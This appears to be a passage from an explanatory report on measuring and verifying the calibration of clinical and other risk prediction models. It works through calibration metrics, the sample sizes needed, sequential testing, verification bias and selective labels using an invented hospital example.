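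The intercept of −0.72 is the fitted log-odds for a patient with a forecast of 50%, and it corresponds to a risk of 33%. To measure how far the forecasts are too high overall, an analyst fixes the slope at 1 and fits only the intercept, which gives about −0.10 for the hospital. The guide to the CalibrationCurves software on CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistical language R, gives both formulas and uses the name "calibration intercept" for the version with the slope fixed. Someone who mistook −0.72 for that version would conclude that the real odds of deterioration were about half the forecast odds, when overall they are about nine-tenths.

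Published papers also differ on what the sign of the intercept means. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* states that an intercept above 0 indicates that a model overestimates risk. But in the formula, a positive intercept raises the observed probability above the forecast, which implies that the model underestimates risk.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that shows why the intercept and slope are useful. Its developers used data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of the patients had the disease. Other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The forecasts in Innsbruck were too high, with an intercept of −1.04, and too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. Someone who knew only the two base rates would have expected them to be too low.

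A model can have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 and still give forecasts that are too high in one part of the range and too low in another, because these two numbers describe only one shape of curve.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A patient with a forecast of 60% who deteriorates adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the total, and one with the same forecast who stays well adds 0.36. Lower scores are better. The hospital's average is 0.0576.

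The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score divides into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.00167 − 0.00481 + 0.06078 = 0.05764

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size. Despite the name, a lower figure is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the base rate, so it grows as the system separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Uncertainty, which no forecasting system can change, is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.065 × 0.935.

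A system that gives every patient the base rate has perfect reliability but no resolution. If the hospital did this, the reliability and resolution terms would both be zero and the Brier score would be 0.0608.

Comparing a system with this useless alternative gives the scaled Brier score:

scaled Brier score = 1 − 0.0576 ÷ 0.0608 = 0.05

The hospital's system therefore does only 5% better than always forecasting the base rate. Perfect calibration would raise this to about 8%, so most of the remaining error has other causes. Gopalan and Hu point out that the score cannot show whether that error comes from chance or from patterns the model has failed to learn.

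Raw Brier scores are misleading when base rates differ. ADNEX's score of 0.133 in the 894 women is much higher than the hospital's 0.0576, but 49% of the women had cancer, so their outcomes were far more uncertain to begin with. ADNEX's scaled score, which adjusts for the base rate, is 0.47.

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Many familiar measures, including classification accuracy, lack this advantage. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's forecasts with outcome data, its Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118. But its classification accuracy, the share of women it placed on the correct side of the 10% threshold, fell from 79% to 69%, so a developer who judged the model by accuracy would have kept the worse forecasts.

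### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers most often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = (0.70 × 0.01) + (0.20 × 0) + (0.08 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.20) = 0.019

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.019 means the forecasts are wrong by about 2 percentage points on average, but the forecasts for the 200 patients at highest risk are wrong by 20 points. Those patients are only 2% of the total, so their error adds 0.004 to the ECE. The Brier score's reliability term squares the errors, so the same 200 patients account for almost half of it.

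This problem is likely when the event is rare, because most forecasts are then near zero, where large gaps are impossible. Reporting the largest gap alongside the average would reveal the problem.

The ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the cases. If the hospital used two groups, one for forecasts below 50% and one for the rest, its ECE would fall from 0.019 to 0.005, because the forecasts that are too low for the 2% group would nearly cancel those that are too high for the 30% group. Using more groups reduces this cancellation but leaves fewer cases in each, so the observed frequencies become noisier, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) explains. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) cites earlier findings that the ranking of models by calibration error can change with the size of the groups.

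Gopalan and Hu give an extreme example with two equally common cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A forecast of 50% for both is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. Changing the forecasts to 49.99% for the first case and 50.01% for the second moves each slightly closer to the truth, but the ECE jumps to almost 0.5. Grouping the forecasts before calculating the ECE gives a result near 0 or near 0.5, depending on whether the number of groups is odd or even.

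A larger sample does not solve the problem in general. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proves that no method can estimate the squared version of the ECE accurately for every possible pattern of outcomes. If a model's forecasts can take any value in some range around 50%, some pattern will always make the average estimate wrong by at least 0.125, however many cases there are. The proof relies on strange patterns in which the error changes abruptly between nearly identical forecasts. The result does not apply to the hospital, whose system issues only four different forecasts.

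An uninformative forecast can have a lower ECE than a perfectly informed one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which people's true risks are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who gives everyone 50% has an ECE close to 0 in a large sample. A forecaster who knows each person's true risk gives everyone a different number, so each group contains one person, whose outcome is 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3. Grouping similar forecasts reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

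This conflicts with the 2024 guidance from Van Calster and colleagues, which lists the ECE as strictly proper. The base-rate forecast is a counterexample because it also has an expected gap of zero in the whole population. Developers who choose between versions of a model by ECE alone may therefore pick the one that gives staff less information.

The ECE is still useful for limiting the possible harm from trusting miscalibrated forecasts. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) repeats the known result that if the best and worst outcomes of a decision are one unit apart, the average loss is at most twice the ECE, or 0.038 units per patient for the hospital. This limit holds for any threshold and any choice of actions. But it is an average over all 10,000 patients, and at a 30% threshold the harm falls entirely on the 1,000 whom staff treat.

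### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Many medical papers report the Hosmer-Lemeshow test instead of a measure of calibration. The test compares observed and expected events in each group and produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the forecasts were calibrated. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and internal bleeding, treats a p-value above 0.05 as evidence of good calibration.

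A high p-value may only mean that the study was small. For the hospital's 10,000 patients, the test statistic is about 107 and the p-value is far below 0.001. With about the same percentages in 500 patients, the statistic would be 5.4 and the p-value about 0.25, so the forecast would pass the test with the same 20-point error. In a very large study, a forecast with only a trivial error fails the test.

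The p-value also doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low, or by how much. Van Calster and colleagues recommended against the test in 2019, and the 2024 guidance calls it outdated.

### Subgroups and sites

A forecast can match the overall outcome rate and still be wrong for every patient. The hospital forecast a 10% risk, and 200 of 2,000 patients deteriorated. Suppose half were surgical patients, of whom 50 deteriorated, and half were medical patients, of whom 150 did. The real risks were then 5% for the surgical group and 15% for the medical group. None of the measures above would detect this error, because they use only the forecasts and the outcomes.

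To find such errors, an analyst has to repeat the check within each subgroup. The malnutrition study compares the calibration of a model already in use in a large healthcare system by race, gender, hospital, type of hospital and type of insurer. It adjusts for the number of comparisons, because some differences will appear by chance when enough groups are compared.

Computer scientists have developed a stricter version of the same idea, called multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many subgroups that the developers specify. Gopalan and Hu note that the choice of subgroups depends on the data and computing power available. Each further division also leaves fewer patients per group, the same problem that makes strong calibration impossible to check.

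Differences between hospitals can be just as large. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, examined ADNEX in 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals, merging the smallest hospitals to leave 14 centres. The share of tumours that were malignant ranged from 16% to 72% between centres, and the average forecast ranged from 10% to 53%, so the forecasts followed much of the variation. They were too low in the combined data, but earlier research on the same patients had found that calibration differed considerably between hospitals.

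A single curve for all the hospitals can be wrong for each of them. To avoid this, Barreñada and colleagues recommend fitting a smoothed curve for each hospital, combining the curves statistically and adding a 95% prediction interval, which shows where a new hospital's curve is likely to lie. This interval is usually wider than the confidence interval around the average curve, and is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt a system. For individual hospitals' curves, especially those of small hospitals, they recommend a different model that draws each curve towards the average.

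### Replacements for the ECE and current guidance

Several recent papers propose a better single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises practitioners to replace the ECE with the Brier score's reliability term, which it describes as free of grouping. The term's definition contains no groups, but the term is the same quantity as the squared ECE, so it is just as hard to estimate when the forecasts can take any value.

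Chatterjee and Barber propose an estimator of that quantity, rankECE, that doesn't require choosing groups. An analyst sorts the cases by forecast and calculates each case's error, which is the outcome minus the forecast. The analyst multiplies each error by the error of the next case in the list, then adds up the products and divides by the number of cases. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same forecast, so if that forecast is right, the products average zero. If it is 20 points too high, the errors average −0.2 and the products average (−0.2)² = 0.04.

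On the hospital's data, rankECE would be about 0.0017, the same as the reliability term. Chatterjee and Barber prove that its average never exceeds the true value. It is far below that value only when the calibration error changes erratically from one forecast to the next.

Hartline and colleagues designed their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, so that true probabilities always get the best expected score. It divides the cases into two groups at a randomly chosen forecast and adds up forecast minus outcome within each group. It squares the two sums, adds them, divides by the square of the number of cases and averages the result over every possible dividing point. The hospital's figure is about 0.00007, more than ten times what chance alone would produce. The measure therefore detects the miscalibration, but few managers could interpret the figure.

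*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) addresses the case where the labels are themselves probabilities. For example, a hospital might record a label of 0.67 if two of three reviewers judge that a patient had sepsis. The proposed measure compares forecasts with the average label in each group. It is identical to the ECE when every label is 0 or 1, so it also depends on how the forecasts are grouped.

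All of these measures reduce calibration to one number, which cannot show whether forecasts are too high or too low, or for whom. This is why recent medical guidance prefers a plot. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the 2024 guidance, assesses 32 measures and recommends reporting four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
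- a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, shown across a range of thresholds
- a plot of the forecasts for cases with the event and for cases without it

The 2024 version describes the observed-to-expected ratio, the intercept and slope, and the ECE as acceptable but not essential. It recommends smoothed calibration plots over grouped ones. Whenever researchers test a model on new patients or at a new site, it strongly recommends a plot with confidence intervals. When they test a model on the population that supplied the training data, it describes the slope alone as acceptable, since the slope is enough to reveal overfitting.

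*The Hitchhiker's Guide* comes from machine learning rather than medical statistics, but it also calls reliability diagrams the primary diagnostic tool. *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics*, a news report on a 2026 review in The Lancet Digital Health, says that fairness checks on subgroups need more than one metric and should include both calibration and the effect on decisions. The invented hospital would therefore draw a separate reliability diagram for surgical and medical patients and calculate the net benefit for each group at the threshold staff actually use.

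## How many checked cases does a calibration claim need?

Plotting surgical and medical patients separately splits the same 10,000 outcomes between two curves, so each curve is less certain than the combined one. A system still under development has this problem with all its figures.

### The invented hospital after 1,000 patients

Of the 200 patients with a forecast of 60%, 80 deteriorated. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with this result. One standard method keeps every rate p for which

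|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where n is the number of patients. If the true rate were 60%, the observed share among 200 patients would usually fall within 7 points of it. The actual share was 20 points lower. The interval runs from about 33% to 47%, which rules out the forecast.

Suppose staff had checked when only 20 patients had received this forecast and 8 had deteriorated. The share is again 40%, but with 20 patients, chance alone can produce a gap of 21 points. The interval now runs from about 22% to 61%, which includes the forecast of 60%.

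The same thing happens at the other levels if the hospital has a tenth of the patients and the same percentages:

| Risk forecast | Interval after 1,000 patients | Interval after 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% to 4.5% | 2.6% to 3.4% |
| 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% | 8.8% to 11.4% |
| 30% | 13% to 30% | 17% to 23% |
| 60% | 22% to 61% | 33% to 47% |

After 1,000 patients, every forecast lies inside its interval, although three of the four are wrong. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which combines the four levels, would give a p-value of about 0.03. Staff would have reason to suspect the forecasts but could not tell which ones were wrong.

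An interval from 22% to 61% is too wide to show that a forecast inside it is calibrated, because the true rate could also be 30% or 50%. To claim calibration, the hospital needs every value in the interval to be close enough to the forecast that the difference would not change a decision. Only the 10% forecast nearly meets this standard. After 10,000 patients, the hospital can say that this forecast is right to within about 1.5 points, at least for its patients as a whole.

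For an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point error in the highest forecast, the hospital needs about 50 patients with that forecast. Only 2% of patients receive it, so the hospital needs about 2,500 patients overall. Detecting the 1-point error in the lowest forecast requires about 1,750 patients with that forecast, which also means about 2,500 overall.

### Published minimum sizes

The older advice is to count events rather than patients. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. Researchers still use this rule. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use*, which tests a mortality score for intensive care patients, cites the rule as its only reason for expecting to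 have enough data.

The rule is too lenient for calibration. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which the interval for the calibration slope could be 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 wide with 200. A study with 100 events might therefore report a perfect slope of 1 when the true slope was anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.23.

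Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replace the rule with a calculation for each model and setting. Researchers decide how narrow they want the interval to be for each measure. They then assume a base rate, a spread of forecasts and a level of performance, usually from the study that built the model. Each measure yields its own sample size, and the largest becomes the minimum. For the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, give the formula as

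standard error of ln(O/E) = √((1 − base rate) ÷ (N × base rate))

where N is the number of patients.

Riley and colleagues apply the method to a model that predicts deterioration in adults admitted with covid-19, of whom 43% deteriorate. Estimating the AUC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients, and estimating the O/E ratio with an interval 0.22 wide requires 423. The calibration slope requires 949 patients, including 408 events, for an interval 0.3 wide, so the study needs at least 949. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* adds measures for models that classify patients by a threshold, and the slope again requires the largest sample.

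An interval for the slope is hard to picture, so Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model at several sizes and drew all the calibration curves on one plot:

| Patients | Events | Typical spread of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

With only 100 patients, the calibration curves were almost useless. At forecasts of 0% to 5%, the observed frequency ranged from 0% to about 30%, even though the model was exactly right. For larger samples, Riley and colleagues doubt that the gain from increasing the sample from 949 to 2,137 patients is worthwhile.

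Sadatsafavi and colleagues object that the calculation assumes the model's performance is known, when the study is meant to measure it. Their Bayesian version uses a range of plausible values and can give a sample size with, for example, a 90% chance of reaching the desired precision. They also find that a study needs far fewer patients if it only aims to choose correctly between using the model, treating everyone and treating nobody. A hospital could reasonably start using a model on that evidence, but the result holds for only one threshold. A hospital that wants to change the threshold or tell patients their risk needs the larger study.

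### What makes the number larger

Calibration claims about rare events need the most checked cases. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, calculates how many patients are needed to get an interval 0.2 wide for the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio. That takes about 400 patients if half have the event, 1,538 if 20% do, and 18,839 if 2% do.

The invented hospital has a base rate of 6.5%, so it would need about 4,600 patients to get the O/E interval that took 423 in the covid-19 example. It may not need that much precision, because the ratio measures relative error, and an 11% error in a base rate of 6.5% is only 0.7 percentage points.

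A model whose forecasts are close together also needs more cases, because the slope is harder to estimate when forecasts vary less. Riley and colleagues found this when they assumed a narrower mix of patients. It probably helps explain why *Deriving the anticholinergic medication index for delirium and falls in older people* planned for 60,000 patients and at least 4,000 events to get a slope interval 0.2 wide, while the covid-19 model needed 918 events for the same width.

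Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend checking calibration in key subgroups, such as ethnic groups, and at every time point the model forecasts. Each subgroup needs its own full sample. If the covid-19 calculation held for a group making up 5% of patients, researchers would need about 19,000 patients to include 949 from that group.

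If an agency takes a year to gather enough cases for a two-year forecast, it has its answer after three years, because it must wait two years for the outcomes of the last cases. It also needs more cases if some outcomes will be missing. Riley and colleagues raise their sample from 949 patients to 999 to allow for 5% missing outcomes.

### The rule of three

Checking individual outputs cannot establish calibration, but it can reveal errors such as a forecast based on another patient's record. If reviewers find no serious errors during development, managers want to know how much that proves.

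If a share p of all outputs contains a serious error, the probability that n randomly chosen outputs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. A hospital with 250 clean checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.2%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 clean checks. A single error in the 250 would raise the bound to about 1.9%.

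Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who reported series of operations without a death. They limit it to samples above 30 because the approximation is too rough for smaller ones. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, reports no false admissions among 20 components and gives the exact upper limit of 13.9%, where the rule would give 15%. The result counted as a pass because the evaluation's tolerance was 20%, but it is compatible with a false admission rate of one in eight.

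*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. If the true rate of harmful outputs is 1 in 1,000, a test with 250 prompts has a 78% chance of finding none. With 5,000 prompts, the chance is 0.7%.

The rule rests on three assumptions:

- **The reviewer picks outputs at random from live use.** Clean results on easy or unusual cases put no limit on the error rate elsewhere, and a biased choice can distort calibration figures too.
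- **Errors are independent.** If they cluster, for example because one ward's monitor sends faulty data, 250 checks contain less information than they seem to. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of checks by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ the correlation within clusters. With 25 checks from each of ten wards and a correlation of 0.1, the 250 checks are worth about 74, and the bound rises to roughly 4%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a model of the clustering for the final figure.
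- **Reviewers notice every serious error.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any zero count to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long. If reviewers catch only 70% of serious errors, the bound from 250 clean checks is 1.7% instead of 1.2%.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule also applies within age and sex groups. If 50 of the 250 checks were on patients over 80, the bound for that group is about 6%.

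### Repeated looks

A hospital waiting for enough outcomes will want to look at the results as they arrive. An ordinary test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time if staff run it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. In the simulations in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026), ten looks raised the rate to 21%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that anyone who repeats such a test forever will eventually get an alarm, even from a perfectly stable model.

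The simplest remedy is to plan the number of looks and divide the 5% among them. With ten planned looks, this reduced Ebrahim's false alarm rate to 3%. The staff must keep to the plan, and the stricter standard at each look makes real errors harder to detect.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use e-values, which allow any number of looks. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose staff at the invented hospital suspect that the true rate behind the 60% forecast is 40%. They start at 1 and multiply after each patient with that forecast:

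- by 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 if the patient deteriorates
- by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 if the patient stays well

If the forecast is right, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1, so the running product does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often staff check it. In this example, it passes 20 once the patients who stayed well outnumber those who deteriorated by eight.

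If the true rate is 40%, this takes 40 patients on average. After the 20 patients described earlier, the product would be only about 5. A fixed-size test needs about 50 patients for an 80% chance of finding the same error. The sequential test is often quicker because staff can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but an unlucky run can take twice as long.

Staff must choose each multiplier before they know the outcome, and the choice determines which errors they can find. A test built to detect a true rate of 40% would almost never detect a true rate of 80%. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) tests for a wider range of errors by estimating the calibration curve instead of assuming one alternative.

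Late outcomes are also a problem because, according to *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), the simple running product is no longer valid when forecasts are made more than one period ahead. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives one solution, which is to raise the threshold from 20 to 20 × e × ln(k) for forecasts made k periods ahead. For daily forecasts of an outcome 30 days later, the threshold rises to about 185, so the hospital needs much stronger evidence before it can act.

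*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) tests a sequential method on American mortgages, using models that predict which borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, and the forecasts become too low even if the model still ranks borrowers well. Xu's test takes the number of early repayments each month as given and uses only which loans they were. It therefore isolates the calibration slope, and its lifetime false alarm risk is 5%. The test assumes that, given their scores, borrowers act independently within each month.

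From 2016 to 2025, the overall level was outside Xu's tolerance in about 60% of months, but the slope test never raised an alarm. A lender with those results could correct the level without rebuilding the model.

### Model updates

One of Xu's models was retrained every January. In January 2005, at the first retraining after monitoring began, a related test for changes in the slope raised an alarm. The new slope was closer to 1, so the update had probably improved the forecasts. This is only one alarm, and the test also raised alarms in about 6% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed. But if the retraining caused the alarm, figures that combined the months before and after it would not have described either version of the model.

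The strict rule is to restart the count of checked cases after every update. Under that rule, a county that updated its two-year forecasting model every year would replace each version before any of that version's forecasts had run the full two years.

Two methods can preserve some of the earlier evidence. Developers can run the new version on stored cases with known outcomes, provided they exclude cases used for training and the stored inputs match what the live system receives. The kidney model in Toronto failed because the image format changed, and a test on the old files would have missed that change. Reviewers can also reuse a random sample of checked outputs. If the new version gives the same output, the earlier verdict stands, so they need to review only the outputs that changed.

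The other way is to give the earlier evidence partial weight. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts who have seen no events should use what they already know. A hospital might count 250 clean checks of the old version at half weight. With 125 clean checks of the new version, it would again have a bound of about 1.2%. The half weight is a judgment about how much the update changed, and no data can support it until reviewers have checked some of the new outputs. A half weight is easier to defend after a small adjustment than after a change of model or data feed.

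Showing that an update reduced errors takes even more checks. By Kaur's figures, reviewers can show that a version's error rate is below 1% with 299 checks that find no errors. To have an 80% chance of showing that a new version has halved a 1% error rate, they need about 3,700 checks of each version.

The count of checked cases may also have to restart when conditions change, even if the model stays the same. Before covid-19 vaccines were available, researchers had tested the deterioration model on 8,239 patients in London with good results. Riley and colleagues still called for a new study, because vaccines and new treatments had changed the patients' risks.

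### Fewer human checks

When the records do not show directly whether the event happened, two methods reduce the number of files that doctors must read.

**Stratified sampling** spreads those readings across the forecast levels. If doctors read 500 of the invented hospital's files at random, about ten will come from patients with a forecast of 60%, and the interval for that group will run from about 17% to 69%. If they read 125 files at each level, that interval will run from 32% to 49%, while the standard error of the overall rate will rise only from 1.1 to 1.2 points. Doctors must choose files at random within each level, and the analyst must weight each level by its share of all patients. Without the weights, the extra high-risk patients would make the base rate look far too high.

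**Prediction-powered inference** combines many automated labels with a few human ones. Suppose software checks all 10,000 patient files for sepsis and finds it in 3.4%. Doctors read a random 500 of those files and find four septic patients whom the software missed and one whom it wrongly labelled as septic. The software's count in that sample was too low by 3 in 500, or 0.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.0%. The method works even if the software is biased, because it uses the human labels to measure the bias and remove it.

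Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate as

(V − E + E ÷ π) ÷ T

Here V is the variance of the human labels, E is the average squared difference between human and automated labels, π is the share of cases that people check, and T is the number of cases. In the sepsis example, V is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 and E is 0.01, since doctors and software disagreed on 1% of files. The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 from the 500 human labels alone. Without the software, doctors would have to read about 1,700 files to get the same standard error.

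The gain disappears when E approaches V, which happens easily with rare events. If the software disagreed with the doctors on 4% of files, it would be 96% accurate, the same as software that never reported sepsis, and the combined estimate would be slightly worse than the human labels alone.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also work out how many cases people should check. If the software costs a hundredth as much per file as a doctor, it is best for doctors to check about 6% of the files in the sepsis example. When the software's errors are mostly in cases that are recognisably difficult, it is better to check those cases more often and correct for the unequal chances of being checked.

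In one test, this approach reached a given precision with about 40% of the budget needed when using expensive labels alone, but those labels came from a larger AI model, not from people. On a task with human labels, choosing difficult cases to check was little better than choosing cases at random.

The method assumes that cases come independently from one stable population, that the human label is correct, and that every case has some chance of a human check. The best share also depends on V and E, which nobody knows at the start. When Angelopoulos and colleagues had no similar dataset, they had the expensive rater label the first 200 cases to estimate V and E.

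To check calibration, the hospital would have to repeat the estimate at each forecast level. Only 200 patients have a forecast of 60%, and reviewing 6% of them would give just 12 human labels, so doctors may as well read all 200 files.

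## How can human review distort the evidence on calibration?

Doctors who read the files of all 200 patients with a forecast of 60% learn how often those patients deteriorated, but nothing about the 7,000 patients with a forecast of 2%. Reviewers also act on what they find, which can change the outcome, and they may see the score before they decide whether the event happened. Reviewing more patients in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without removing the resulting errors.

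### Checking only flagged cases

Suppose the invented hospital checks only the 3,000 patients with forecasts of 10% or more, and reviewers find that 440 of them deteriorated. Another 210 patients deteriorated among the 7,000 nobody checked, so the system's true sensitivity is 440 ÷ 650, or 68%. The system seems to have caught every event because the hospital knows only about the 440. This error is partial verification bias, which arises when an organisation establishes true outcomes only for the cases its system flagged.

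If the hospital assumes that everyone it did not check stayed well, its calibration figures are wrong too:

| Measure | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 68% |
| Observed frequency at a forecast of 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Base rate | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The observed frequencies at 10%, 30% and 60% are still right, because reviewers checked everyone at those levels. But the 2% forecast, which is really too low, now looks too high.

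The remedy is a random audit of unflagged cases. If reviewers read 350 of the 7,000 files, they should find 10 or 11 patients who deteriorated. Each of these stands for 20 patients, because every file had a 1 in 20 chance of selection. The general formula is

estimated number of events = sum of (yᵢ ÷ πᵢ) over all checked cases

where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened in case i and 0 if it did not, and πᵢ is the chance that reviewers would check that case. Here πᵢ is 1 for flagged patients and 0.05 for the rest. If the audit finds 10 events, the estimate is 440 + 10 ÷ 0.05 = 640, and the estimated sensitivity is 440 ÷ 640, or 69%.

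With only ten events, the 95% interval for the sensitivity is wide, from about 55% to 80%. An audit of 1,400 files would narrow this to roughly 61% to 74% but take four times the work. The weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly record a deterioration in 1% of the patients who stayed well, they add three or four false events to the sample of 350, and these become about 68 after weighting. Having a second reader check each event found in the audit would take little extra work and remove many of these mistakes.

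The audit must sample unflagged patients at random. Suppose nurses instead choose 350 who worry them, and 35 of these deteriorate. Multiplying by 20 gives 700 missed events, more than three times the real number. Counting only the 35 gives a sensitivity of 93%, which is also wrong.

Without a random audit, analysts can sometimes estimate πᵢ from the records. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for medical tests in 1983. It assumes that, among patients with the same test result and recorded characteristics, those the doctors checked resemble those they didn't. The assumption fails if doctors chose patients for reasons missing from the records. The correction also doesn't work for a group that nobody ever checks, because πᵢ is then zero.

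*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which doctors' choices determine which patients have labels. Some AI models screen electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common, for structural heart disease. Only an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, can confirm the disease, so developers have labels only for patients whose doctors ordered one. The disease is probably more common among those patients than among all patients who have had an electrocardiogram.

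Suppose the model catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 30% of the patients sent for an echocardiogram have the disease, 77% of those flagged will have it. If only 5% of all patients with an electrocardiogram have it, the figure drops to 30%. A hospital looking for undiagnosed disease needs the 30% figure, but its existing data would show 77%. Joshi and colleagues suggest reweighting the data to match the patients the hospital will use the model on. A random audit would be more reliable, but the hospital would have to pay for echocardiograms that no doctor had thought necessary.

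### Outcomes that nobody can observe

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court cannot find out whether the defendant would have returned for trial if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. A hospital that skipped some files doesn't have this problem, because it can go back and read them.

Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 defendants a 30% risk of missing their trial. Judges release 600 of them, and 120 (20%) miss it, so the forecast looks 10 percentage points too high. But the judges may have noticed something in court that wasn't in the system's data, and detained the people most likely to miss trial. If 180 of the 400 detained defendants would have missed theirs, the total would have been 300 in 1,000, which matches the 30% forecast.

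Nobody can observe those 180, but an analyst can calculate the range of possible true rates. The true rate is 12% if none of the 400 would have failed to appear and 52% if all of them would have. This calculation is easy and needs no assumptions about the judges, but the range is often too wide to be useful.

Differences between judges can narrow the range in which the true failure-to-appear rate could lie. If the court assigns cases at random, every judge sees similar defendants. Suppose the most lenient judge would release 900 of every 1,000 defendants with this forecast, and 240 of the 900 fail to appear. The true rate must then lie between 24% and 34%. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the same differences to compare algorithms with judges. Its method starts with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and has the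 algorithm choose which of them to hold until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how many of the people released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge failed to appear. The method depends on random assignment and provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would hold.

An organisation can also make some decisions at random to see the outcomes. For example, a lender can approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and accept the extra defaults to get the data. But a court can hardly release people at random if it thinks they are dangerous.

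Human review can distort the evidence on calibration for Allegheny County's screening tool, which predicts court-ordered removal from home. A court is less likely to learn about a child if staff decide not to investigate, so a low score may count as a correct forecast even if the child later suffers harm. Injuries treated in hospital would be a more independent check, but would miss neglect that causes no injury.

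### Forecasts that change the outcome

Of the invented hospital's 200 patients with a forecast of 60%, 80 deteriorated. Suppose that happened under ordinary care, before staff could see the forecasts. Staff now see them and give a treatment that halves the risk, so 40 of the next 200 such patients deteriorate. The observed frequency falls from 40% to 20%, and the forecast's error seems to grow from 20 points to 40. Even a forecast of 40%, which would have been correct under ordinary care, would look 20 points too high. The hospital might lower its forecasts to match and, as a result, stop giving the treatment that worked.

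Discrimination seems to get worse too. If staff also treat the patients with a forecast of 30%, with the same effect, 120 fewer patients deteriorate, but the system's AUC falls from 0.73 to 0.67 even though the system has not changed.

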